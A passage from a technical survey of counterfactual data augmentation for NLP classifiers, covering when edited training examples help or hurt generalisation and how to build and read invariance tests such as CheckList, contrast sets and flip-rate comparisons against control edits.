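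Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis through Non-counterfactual Augmentations*, tested both kinds of edit on the task of judging a reviewer's opinion of one thing, the target. In "Tasty burgers and crispy fries", the opinion of the burgers depends on "tasty" and not on "crispy". Their label-flipping edits reversed the opinion of the target, while their label-preserving edits, which they call "non-counterfactual", added remarks expressing the opposite sentiment about other things. The table shows a large RoBERTa model's accuracy on altered laptop reviews.

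| Change to the test sentence | No added data | Label-flipping edits | Label-preserving edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the target reversed | 61.5% | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| Opinions of other things reversed | 83.7% | 55.1% | 85.8% |
| Remarks about other things added | 80.5% | 66.6% | 84.6% |

Label-flipping edits helped only when the test reversed the opinion about the target. On the other tests they hurt performance a lot, perhaps because the model learned to change its answer whenever any opinion in the sentence changed. Simple rules generated these edits automatically, so human edits might have done better.

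The comparison also favours the label-preserving edits, because the researchers added a training penalty for differences between the model's probabilities for an original and its edited copy. On restaurant reviews, the model got every version of a sentence right 59.5% of the time with no added data, 59.3% with the edited copies but no penalty, and 63.3% with both.

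## Why does counterfactual augmentation often fail to improve generalisation?

Adding edited copies to a dataset also makes it larger, which usually improves the classifier. To find out whether the editing itself helps, researchers have to compare edited examples with the same number of ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues' edited film reviews did well in this comparison. In question answering and natural language inference, edited examples have mostly been no better than ordinary ones, and worse on some tests.

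### Equal amounts of data

In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) asked when editing questions is worth paying for. They used BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer. Crowdworkers edited about 4,000 of the questions, adding or removing up to four words to reverse the answer. They kept editing each question until they found a version that a trained RoBERTa model was unsure about. This produced 17,323 questions in clusters of about four.

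Let r be the cost of an edited question as a fraction of the cost of a new one. A budget that pays for b new questions will also pay for

b / (1 + 3r)

clusters of one new question and three edits. With a budget of 1,500, that makes 1,500 questions in total if edits cost as much as new questions, about 2,140 if they cost 60% as much, and 3,000 if they cost a third as much.

When edits cost the same as new questions, training on the clusters was no better than training on separate questions on two of the three test sets. When edits cost 60% as much, the clusters did 3 to 5 points better, but the same budget then bought over 40% more questions. The case for editing therefore depends heavily on how much cheaper edits are. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 for each edited question and estimated that a new one might cost $0.60, but they didn't know what BoolQ's questions had actually cost. *Counterfactually-Augmented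 SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) cites evidence that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one.

The full BoolQ training set (9,427 questions) and the full set of edited clusters (9,727 questions) are almost the same size. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on each set and on both together.

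| Test questions | Trained on BoolQ | Trained on edited clusters | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1% | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| BoolQ, edited by crowdworkers | 68.7% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
| BoolQ, edited by experts | 71.1% | 69.3% | 76.4% |
| MultiRC, a different dataset | 70.3% | 76.5% | 78.8% |

Training on the edited clusters helped on MultiRC, but that test has only 260 questions, so the 6.2-point gain amounts to about 16 questions. On questions edited by experts, training on the clusters worked slightly worse than training on ordinary data, even though the model had seen thousands of edited questions. It had apparently learned something about how crowdworkers edit. Training on both sets did better on three of the four tests, but it used twice as much data.

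Huang and colleagues ran the comparison for NLI by training RoBERTa on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and revised SNLI pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, with 20 training runs for each set. On MNLI, which draws on more varied texts than SNLI, the edited set did no better than the ordinary set of the same size. It did better than the 1,700 originals alone, so adding the edits was useful if no other data was available.

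On Naik and colleagues' test with "and false is not true", the model trained on the edited set did worse than the model trained on the ordinary set. It also did worse than a model trained on only the 1,700 originals in the edited set, so adding the other 6,600 examples made the model less reliable on this test.

In *PairCFR*, a study of a new training method, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later made the same comparison with training sets of equal size and got closely matching results.

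| Test data | BERT, ordinary / edited | RoBERTa, ordinary / edited |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, first five genres | 57.4% / 58.5% | 70.4% / 70.4% |
| MNLI, other five genres | 59.4% / 60.8% | 71.3% / 70.8% |
| Added negation | 41.0% / 35.4% | 52.5% / 45.8% |

Edited examples help less than ordinary ones partly because they repeat each other. Huang and colleagues counted 60,200 distinct four-word sequences in the 8,300 ordinary pairs, 42,500 in the edited set and 21,500 in the 1,700 originals. The edited set was more varied than the originals and gave better results, but it also had almost five times as many labelled examples, which could explain the improvement just as well.

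### Relevant features cancel too

Repetition might explain why edited data is no better than ordinary data, but not why it is sometimes worse. Joshi and He found that it can be worse because the cancellation that removes spurious cues also removes every relevant feature the editors did not change.

Suppose the premise is "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can turn the entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. Changing "two" to "three" would have worked equally well, but because the editor left "two" unchanged, it appears once with each label. A simple classifier trained on such pairs learns to rely on the verb and ignore the number.

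Adding a second relevant feature to the linear model from the previous section, which had one relevant and one spurious feature, illustrates the problem. Ordinary training gives each of the three features a weight of 1/4. If editors change both relevant features, those features each get a weight of 1/3 and the spurious one gets zero. If editors change only the first relevant feature, its weight becomes 1/2, and both the second relevant feature and the spurious one get zero. Using the sign of the output as the predicted label gives these accuracies.

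| Training data | Spurious feature as in training | Spurious feature random | Spurious feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Edits to one relevant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Edits to both relevant features | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Training on complete edits is better than training on no edits whenever the spurious feature stops working, but incomplete edits help only if the feature becomes misleading. If the feature merely turns into noise, a model trained on incomplete edits does worse than one trained on none, because losing a good feature hurts performance more than relying a little on a useless one.

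Joshi and He state a general version of this as their Proposition 1. Let m be the share of the relevant signal that the editors change, on a scale where the whole relevant signal has strength 1 and so does the spurious signal. The test data makes the spurious features random. A model's error is the average squared difference between its output and that of an ideal model, which uses all the relevant features and none of the spurious ones. Without edits, the error is 1/6. With incomplete edits, they calculate it as

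1/2 + m/(1 + m) − m

which is greater than 1/6 whenever m is below about 0.767. By this result, editors would have to change more than three quarters of the relevant signal before their work did any good.

That threshold is too high. The proof treats the edited and unedited relevant features as uncorrelated in the test data, but they are correlated because both depend on the label. Restoring the missing term changes the error to

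(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

which exceeds 1/6 only when m is below 0.5. The threshold also depends on the test. If the spurious features were fully reversed instead of random, the error without edits would rise to 7/18, and edits covering just an eighth of the relevant signal would be enough to break even. The proposition's main point survives the correction, since incomplete edits can still be worse than none, but 0.767 is not a figure to plan a dataset around.

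### Do models learn only the edits they have seen?

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI edits by type. Some replace a word or a phrase, some insert or delete words, and others change a negation or a quantity. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of them, all of a single type, then tested it on each type. For comparison, they also trained RoBERTa on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

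| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

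The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but 55.0% on changes of negation, 14 points below the model with ordinary training. The negation test has only 80 examples, so the gap is about 11 answers, but the insertion-trained model also did worse than the ordinary one on three other types of change. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, perhaps because this broad category overlaps with several others.

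The damage depends on how much of the training data is edited. When only 10% of Joshi and He's 7,000 training examples were edits, the model trained on insertions matched the ordinarily trained model on negation, at 77.3%. On BoolQ, where they replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with edits, some types of edit transferred well to others. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on changes of quantity from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on negation edits was less useful and slightly lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements.

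If counterfactual augmentation fails because the edits are too narrow, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He added one edit type at a time, starting with insertions, while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the variety increased.

Collecting more edits did not have the same effect. On MNLI, edited data beat ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data kept improving the model while the benefit of edits levelled off, presumably because workers repeated the same few kinds of change. Adding more edited BoolQ questions even lowered the score on MultiRC. This drop is hard to reconcile with Khashabi and colleagues' result on the same dataset, and both findings are uncertain because MultiRC has few suitable questions.

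Better pretraining also reduced the value of the edits. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the full edited set and 59.7% with an equal amount of ordinary data. RoBERTa, which has had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with the edited set and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He connect this with Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained models can learn from a few rare counterexamples. A strong model may already learn from the varied features in ordinary data, and so have less to gain from edits. Qiu and colleagues did not find that edits made RoBERTa better or worse on MNLI.

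### Cues that the editors add

Cancellation protects a classifier only from cues that were present before editing and that editors leave unchanged, so it does not protect against words that editors add. For example, workers who make contradictions by inserting "not" bring back an artifact that SNLI already had.

Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation word were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited set than in the originals, and that models trained on the edited set relied on this pattern. On the added-negation test, accuracy was 49.6% with edited data and 57.5% with ordinary data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with edited data and 63.3% with ordinary data. Three groups of researchers have found that these edits make models worse on negation tests, which makes this the best-supported harm of the method. The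 edits also strengthened the link between high word overlap and entailment, but this made little difference on HANS, where models trained on either kind of data got fewer than 10% of the non-entailed pairs right.

Gardner and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite direction by asking what kind of editing would leave no single-word correlations. A simplified version of their answer concerns a word that editors leave in place. Let p be the share of original texts containing the word that are negative, and s the probability that an edit changes the label. Among the edited texts containing the word, the share that are negative is

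p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

Half of the edited reviews containing a given word are negative only if half of the original ones were negative or half of the edits change the label. If 80% of the reviews containing "horror" are negative and every edit changes the label, 20% of the edited ones are negative, so the correlation is as strong as before but reversed. If half of the edits change the label, 50% of the edited ones are negative.

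Their full proposition also covers words that editors add or remove. It allows one other solution, which is to remove every word each text contains and add every word it lacks, but nobody could do that and still produce English. They therefore advise editors to change the label about half the time.

Whether edits should change half the labels or all of them depends on whether the originals stay in the training set. The advice to change half applies to the edited texts on their own. The earlier argument for changing every label applies when a developer keeps each original alongside one edited copy, because negative texts then make up half of the combined set only if every edit changes the label.

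Gardner and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with expert edits to BoolQ and IMDb, and both datasets matched. In BoolQ, the label changed in 42.9% of edits for the median word, and almost none of the words in the edited questions had a detectable correlation with the answer. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, and the correlations looked similar before and after editing.

The proof assumes that the words in a text, the choice of which words to edit and the change of label are mutually independent. Gardner and colleagues say that human editors cannot meet this assumption, and that when it fails, editing can introduce correlations into balanced data. For example, editors could start from balanced pairs and change exactly half of the labels, but if they made every contradiction by inserting "not", the word would become an excellent predictor of contradiction. The result is therefore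 more useful for justifying checks on the finished dataset than for guiding how to produce it.

### Editors who guess the context

Label-preserving edits have a related weakness. To rewrite a text as if some attribute had been different, an editor has to imagine who wrote it and why. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that this can go wrong when the editor considers only the most likely explanation. In the paper's example, which has two kinds of reviewer, a classifier has to predict whether a product review is helpful without depending on whether the reviewer liked the product.

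| Reviewer | Tone if they like the product | Tone if they dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward (90%) | Positive | Negative |
| Sarcastic (10%) | Neutral | Positive |

An editor who reads a positive review will assume that its author was straightforward and liked the product, which is right nine times out of ten. The editor then writes a negative version with the same content, and the classifier learns from this pair to treat the positive and negative versions alike. But if the author was sarcastic and disliked the product, the correct counterfactual is a neutral review. Nobody has written one, so the classifier may still treat that version differently.

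Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing in this way never imposes a stricter requirement than true counterfactual invariance and sometimes imposes a weaker one. They recommend prompting editors with all the likely contexts instead of letting them settle on one. The example depends on the training data having no neutral reviews. An editor who came across one would recognise a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product and would write the positive version, which would connect all three. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in real datasets. The problem would matter most where an attribute affects different writers in very different ways.

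### Looser edits

If minimal edits are too narrow, one remedy is to change more of the text. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer et al., 2022) uses a language model to rewrite sentences from film reviews. It first extracts the things a sentence mentions, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 trained only on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence, and the decoding procedure strongly favours versions that mention them too.

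One study compared several kinds of edits by training RoBERTa on 8,173 examples each time. In every row of the table except the first, 2,203 of these examples were edits.

| Source of the edits | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon | IMDb, edited by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% | 86.9% |
| Minimal edits by the better of two programs | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| Looser edits by GPT-2 | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
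| Minimal edits by people | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% | 92.8% |

The looser edits did better than the programs' minimal edits on every test in the table, but outside film reviews they improved results only slightly compared with no edits. When Howard and colleagues increased the number of looser edits from 4,732 to 7,489, accuracy kept rising on the expert-edited film reviews but levelled off on Amazon. Among the looser edits, those closer to the original gave slightly better results on Amazon and Twitter than more distant ones, and dropping the requirement that they mention the same things as the original made results worse on almost every test.

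In a sample of 50, only about half of the rewrites that stayed closer to the original had changed the sentiment. The rest presumably had wrong or unclear labels. Surprisingly, such data still helped, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the variety of the new sentences rather than from reversing the sentiment.

### Training on pairs

Another remedy keeps the edits and changes the training. In ordinary training, the easiest way to separate a text from its edited copy is to rely on the words that differ. Qiu and colleagues add a *contrastive* penalty, which makes the network's representations of texts with the same label more similar and those of texts with different labels less similar. They also put each original in the same training batch as its edited copies. The training minimises

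λ × contrastive loss + (1 − λ) × classification loss

where λ is between 0 and 1. A text still has to differ from its edited copy, which draws attention to the edited words. But it also has to differ from many unrelated texts with other labels, and for that the network needs a wider range of features. Very large batches weakened the effect, probably because the unrelated texts then outnumbered the edited copies by too much.

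The table shows average accuracy on four sentiment test sets from other sources and five NLI test sets, two from MNLI and three from Naik and colleagues' stress tests. All the training sets for each task are the same size. The third row shows results for contrastive training on ordinary data, with extra copies made by machine-translating the texts into another language and back.

| Training | BERT, sentiment | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, sentiment | RoBERTa, NLI |
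|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 85.4% | 52.4% | 87.1% | 64.7% |
| Human edits | 86.3% | 52.7% | 87.6% | 63.8% |
| Contrastive, no label-flipping edits | 85.8% | 52.4% | 89.3% | 65.9% |
| Contrastive, paired human edits | 87.7% | 55.6% | 89.9% | 66.8% |

Combining the edits with the contrastive penalty gave the best result in every column. With BERT, neither did much alone, so the pairing seems to matter. With RoBERTa, contrastive training without label-flipping edits accounts for most of the improvement on sentiment and more than half of it on NLI. A developer with a stronger model could therefore get much of the benefit without paying for edits.

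In a further experiment, this time with T5, Qiu and colleagues used contrastive training to compare 8,300 original and edited pairs with 20,000 ordinary ones. The smaller edited set had a higher average, 64.5% against 61.2%. Nearly all of that difference comes from a 14-point lead on one stress test, which adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. On MNLI itself the two sets were within 1.5 points. Matching more than twice as much ordinary data is still a good result, but the benefit is mostly that fewer examples are needed, and the edited set lost five points on SNLI.

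### Edits written by machines

Language models can now produce edits far more cheaply than people can, but few studies compare these edits with equal amounts of ordinary data. In two that do, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher".

In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) trained student models on 8 to 512 examples, half of them originals and half edits that reversed the teacher model's answer. These students did better than students trained on the same number of originals, especially with 64 examples or fewer. With eight film reviews, one version of the method gained more than 10 points. This fits Joshi and He's finding that edits help most when data is scarce. But the students also learned from the teacher's probabilities, so the result may not carry over to training on labels alone.

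Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, tried the same approach on question answering, using GPT-4o mini to change each passage so that it supported a different answer. On three datasets from other sources, the average score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 53.4 to 54.5 for one family of models and from 57.1 to 57.8 for another. Even these small gains may overstate the benefit of the edits, because the comparison students learned only from the examples that the teacher was least sure about, which Kehelella and Dutta found to be poor training data.

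Studies tend to report larger gains when they add edited examples to the original data without giving the baseline an equal amount of training data. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Hwang and So, 2024) reports that adding generated pairs to Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI originals raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 58.5% to 69.7%. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa reached 70.4% on the same genres with 8,300 ordinary pairs, so adding more ordinary data might have helped as much. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports an increase from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited test pairs, but only from 87.2% to 88.4% on ordinary ones.

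Poor edits can also make models worse. *Macro* (2026) compares several methods of generating multilingual edits, and the edits from one method lowered accuracy on both datasets tested. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), adding edits only in English generally made multilingual models less robust, while adding edits in all the languages worked better, particularly for languages with less training data.

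## How should an invariance test be built and read?

Developers can also use edited texts to test a finished classifier. An *invariance test* changes something in the text that is irrelevant to the label and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A *sensitivity test* makes a small edit that changes the correct label and checks whether the prediction changes to match.

Suppose an airline uses a classifier to sort passengers' messages into complaints and praise, and wants to know whether the city named in a message affects the result. A sound test has seven steps.

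1. Name the feature and the values it can take. Here the feature is the city, and the values are a list of cities.
2. Argue from the task, not from the data, that the label doesn't depend on the feature. "My flight to Denver was cancelled" is a complaint wherever the flight was going.
3. Make the pairs, either by editing real messages or by filling in templates.
4. Check that each edit kept the label and changed nothing else. "Stuck in Paris for another night" may be less of a complaint than "Stuck in Newark for another night".
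5. Run the classifier on both versions and measure how much its output changes.
6. Repeat the measurement with a control edit that should be just as harmless, such as swapping one neutral word for another, because some classifiers react to almost any change.
7. Report accuracy as well. A classifier that calls every message a complaint passes the invariance test perfectly.

### CheckList

The airline example is adapted from CheckList, a testing method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Its users make a table with a row for each ability a model should have, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The three columns are for minimum functionality tests, invariance tests and directional expectation tests. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known labels, such as "The food is not poor". A *directional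 expectation test* makes an edit with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests compare a model's predictions with each other, so they work on unlabelled text.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. For the invariance and directional tests, they edited tweets sent to airlines. The table shows how often each model failed.

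| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: swap place names | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Invariance: swap people's names | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Invariance: swap neutral words | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Invariance: add a random link or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
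| Functionality: "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

A changed prediction counted as an invariance failure only if the probability also changed by more than 0.1, so the table leaves out some borderline cases.

BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the ordinary film-review examples containing negation, but failed 84.8% of the sentences in the last row. Ordinary test examples with "not" often contain other evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model understands negation.

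A test of paraphrase recognition shows why invariance and directional tests should be used together. Ribeiro and colleagues gave BERT and RoBERTa pairs of Quora questions about a named person. Replacing the name in both questions should not change the model's prediction, but BERT failed this test 11.8% of the time and RoBERTa 9.4%. Replacing the name in only one question means the two are no longer paraphrases, and the failure rates on this test were 35.1% for BERT and 30.1% for RoBERTa. A model that ignored names completely would always pass the first test but fail the second.

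The method seems to help people find faults. In a session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's service thought of roughly 30 tests and found previously unknown bugs, although customers had used the service for years. In a separate study, 18 people had two hours to test a BERT model. Those working without guidance wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given CheckList's list of abilities and templates averaged 13.5 tests and 6.2 such bugs. Each group had only six people, but the difference is large. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same kinds of test to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

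### Contrast sets

Templates produce many examples, but the sentences are short and artificial. *Contrast sets* are smaller and closer to ordinary text. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed them in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. An expert takes one test example and writes a few variants, most of which have a different correct label. For example, changing "once" to "before" in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" reverses the order of the two events. As in counterfactually augmented data, most of the surface cues remain, so they point to the wrong answer.

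Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset write the variants, since they know what the dataset should measure. The writers should not look at a model's answers as they work, or they may target that model's quirks. For most of the ten datasets in the study, each variant took one to three minutes to write, so 1,000 variants would take 17 to 50 hours.

The main measure is *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original.

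| Dataset and task | Variants per original | Score on original test | Score on variants | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM, whether an argument supports a claim | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8% |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| MATRES, order of events | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6% |
| DROP, reasoning about numbers in a passage | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
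| English parsing, attaching a phrase to the right word | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

(The DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.)

The variants might be harder than the originals. To check this, members of the research team answered examples from four datasets that other members had edited. Their accuracy fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, compared with 9.6 for the models. The drops were 1.2 and 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 and 15.2 on a dataset about applying general rules to new situations, and 6.8 and 15.1 on one about what pronouns refer to. Extra difficulty therefore explains only part of the models' drop.

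Consistency can show how a model fails. On IMDb, BERT's consistency was about 78%, almost exactly the lowest that its two accuracies allow, so it almost never got both versions of a review wrong. On about 22% of the reviews, it got only one version right. Since the two versions have opposite labels, BERT must have given both the same answer, even though the opinion was reversed.

The parser did much worse. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demand. Because there are usually only two plausible choices, a consistency of 17.3% suggests that the parser relied mostly on the words before the final phrase and little on the phrase itself.

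Consistency scores are not comparable between datasets, because larger sets are harder to get completely right. Random guessing between two labels would get 25% of pairs right but less than 2% of sets with six examples. BoolQ's 59.0% is therefore better than it looks. If the model's errors had been spread evenly, it would have got only about 17% of the sets completely right, so most of the errors must be in a minority of the sets.

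### Features that should affect the answer

An invariance test is unsuitable for a feature like "not", because changing it often changes the correct label, as Joshi and colleagues point out. A sensitivity test can detect a model that ignores negation. For example, the premise "The shop is open on Sundays" contradicts "The shop is not open on Sundays", and removing "not" should change the answer to "entailment". But a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" could still pass this test. Detecting that shortcut requires examples that all contain "not" but have different labels.

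| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is closed on Sundays | The shop is not open on Sundays | Entailment |
| The shop is open on Sundays | The shop is not open on Sundays | Contradiction |
| The shop sells bread | The shop is not open on Sundays | Neutral |

A model with the shortcut gets only the second of these right.

As with HANS, a model may fail these fixed-feature examples for reasons unrelated to the cue. The first row, for example, also requires matching "closed" with "not open". A partial remedy is to test these other abilities separately, such as by asking whether "The shop is closed on Sundays" entails "The shop is shut on Sundays". If the model classifies many such pairs correctly and fails only when "not" is present, negation is the more likely cause.

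### Measuring the change

The simplest measure for an invariance test is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the predicted label changes. With N pairs, where xᵢ is an original text and xᵢ′ its edited version,

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they are the same. This measure ignores any change that doesn't alter the label, such as a fall in the probability of "complaint" from 0.95 to 0.85. The *mean change in predicted probability* includes these changes:

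(1/N) Σᵢ [p(y | xᵢ′) − p(y | xᵢ)]

Increases and decreases cancel out in this average, so it measures whether the edit shifts predictions in a consistent direction. All the edits therefore have to go the same way, for instance from male to female. An analyst can average the absolute values of the changes to measure their size regardless of direction.

When a feature has many values, the spread of the model's scores across them is also informative. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) puts many names into the same sentences. It measures the average change in score for each name, and the standard deviation and range of scores across names for each sentence.

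The flip rate and the change in probability can give very different impressions. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5. The model was usually so confident that a shift of this size rarely changed its answer. Developers who look only at flips might conclude that the model has no gender bias, then see the bias appear on a harder task where the model is less certain.

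Flip rates also need a margin of error. Suppose the airline edits the city in 500 messages and 30 predictions flip. The flip rate is 6%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500) = 2.1 percentage points

In a separate set of 500 messages, the airline swaps neutral words and 20 predictions flip, a rate of 4% ± 1.7 points. The rate for cities is 2 points higher, with a margin of √(2.1² + 1.7²), or 2.7 points. The true excess could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the test is inconclusive about whether the classifier is more sensitive to cities than to other harmless changes. If the true rates are 6% and 4%, the airline would need about 1,900 messages in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

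A solution that takes less work is to make both edits to the same 500 messages. Some messages are so close to the borderline that almost any edit flips them, and these no longer add noise to the comparison. Suppose that 15 messages flip after both edits, 15 only after the change of city and 5 only after the change of neutral word. The rates are still 6% and 4%, but the margin of error for the difference shrinks to 1.7 points, so the 2-point excess can just be distinguished from zero.

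The simple formula for the margin of error fails when there are no flips, because it gives a margin of zero. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, use Wilson intervals, which handle this case. Under a Wilson interval, zero flips in 100 pairs is compatible with a true flip rate of up to 3.7%.

### Choosing a control edit

CheckList's results show how much a control can change the interpretation of a failure rate. Google's service failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped place names, but it also failed 16.2% of the tests that swapped neutral words, so the first figure is weaker evidence that it relied on place names than it would seem alone. Microsoft's service, BERT and RoBERTa all failed more of the tests that swapped neutral words than of those that swapped place names.

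Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model, on 919 medical exam questions describing patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They explain that changing an attribute in a text always changes some words too, and the model may react to those words instead of the attribute.

A fair control should change about as much text as the edit being tested. When Yang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase patient descriptions, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would make the gender effect look smaller than it is. They match each paraphrase to the number of tokens changed by the targeted edit, trying up to 50 times for each text.

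They used these controls to reanalyse an earlier study of medical advice, which had reported that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, all for one edit that added expressive language, and all on the smaller of two models. Running the model repeatedly on the same text would not have been an adequate control. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

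Because the method found so few effects, Yang and colleagues tested whether it was sensitive enough to find any. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the model, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. This shows that the method can detect a very large effect, but the reanalysis used 100 patient descriptions and a strict significance threshold, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of gender. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would raise the control flip rate and hide real effects.

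A high flip rate is a problem even when the control's rate is similar. If 15% of diagnoses change with the patient's gender and 14% change with a rewording, the model may not be biased against women in particular, but it is too unstable to rely on for a diagnosis. The total flip rate measures this instability, and the excess over the control helps identify its cause.

Basu and Chakraborty used two other controls when testing how names, credentials and phrasing affect language models' decisions. In 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, about 5% of decisions flipped, and they used this figure as the noise level for all eleven models. A single figure can't suit every model, since three had total flip rates below 1.5% on the main test. They also compared each targeted swap with 20 random word substitutions in the same part of the text. They counted a case as a win if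 the targeted swap had a higher flip rate than the random ones, and required wins in more than 55% of cases. But a case can only be a win if the targeted swap flips the decision, so under this definition the share of wins can't exceed the flip rate, which was at most 22.6% in any area they tested. The comparison is a good idea, but the threshold would need to be defined differently.

A control can also change a meaningless detail. *ACE-Align* (2026), which studies how language models simulate survey answers from different kinds of people, changes the respondent's ID or the initial of their name. Changing the respondent's education shifted the answers much more than either of these changes did.

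### When the edit changes too much

Control edits account for a model's sensitivity to harmless changes, but not for edits that alter something else important. The most direct way to check for such edits is to have people read a sample of the pairs. Researchers also use automatic measures. *iFlip* (2026), a method of generating counterfactual texts, compares numerical representations of the two versions to measure how similar they are in meaning, and uses a language model to measure how fluent the new one is. Neither measure can guarantee that the label is the same, since dropping one "not" can reverse the meaning of a fluent sentence. The method's third measure has the same formula as the flip rate, but a high rate is a success for *iFlip* because it aims to change the model's prediction. An invariance test can't check its edits this way, because the tested model's response is what the test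 is meant to measure.

Language models can also judge the edits. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which looks for the features that reward models respond to, uses two models to score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it changes the target feature and little else. One of these models also wrote the rewrites and may score them too highly, so the second judge is a useful precaution.

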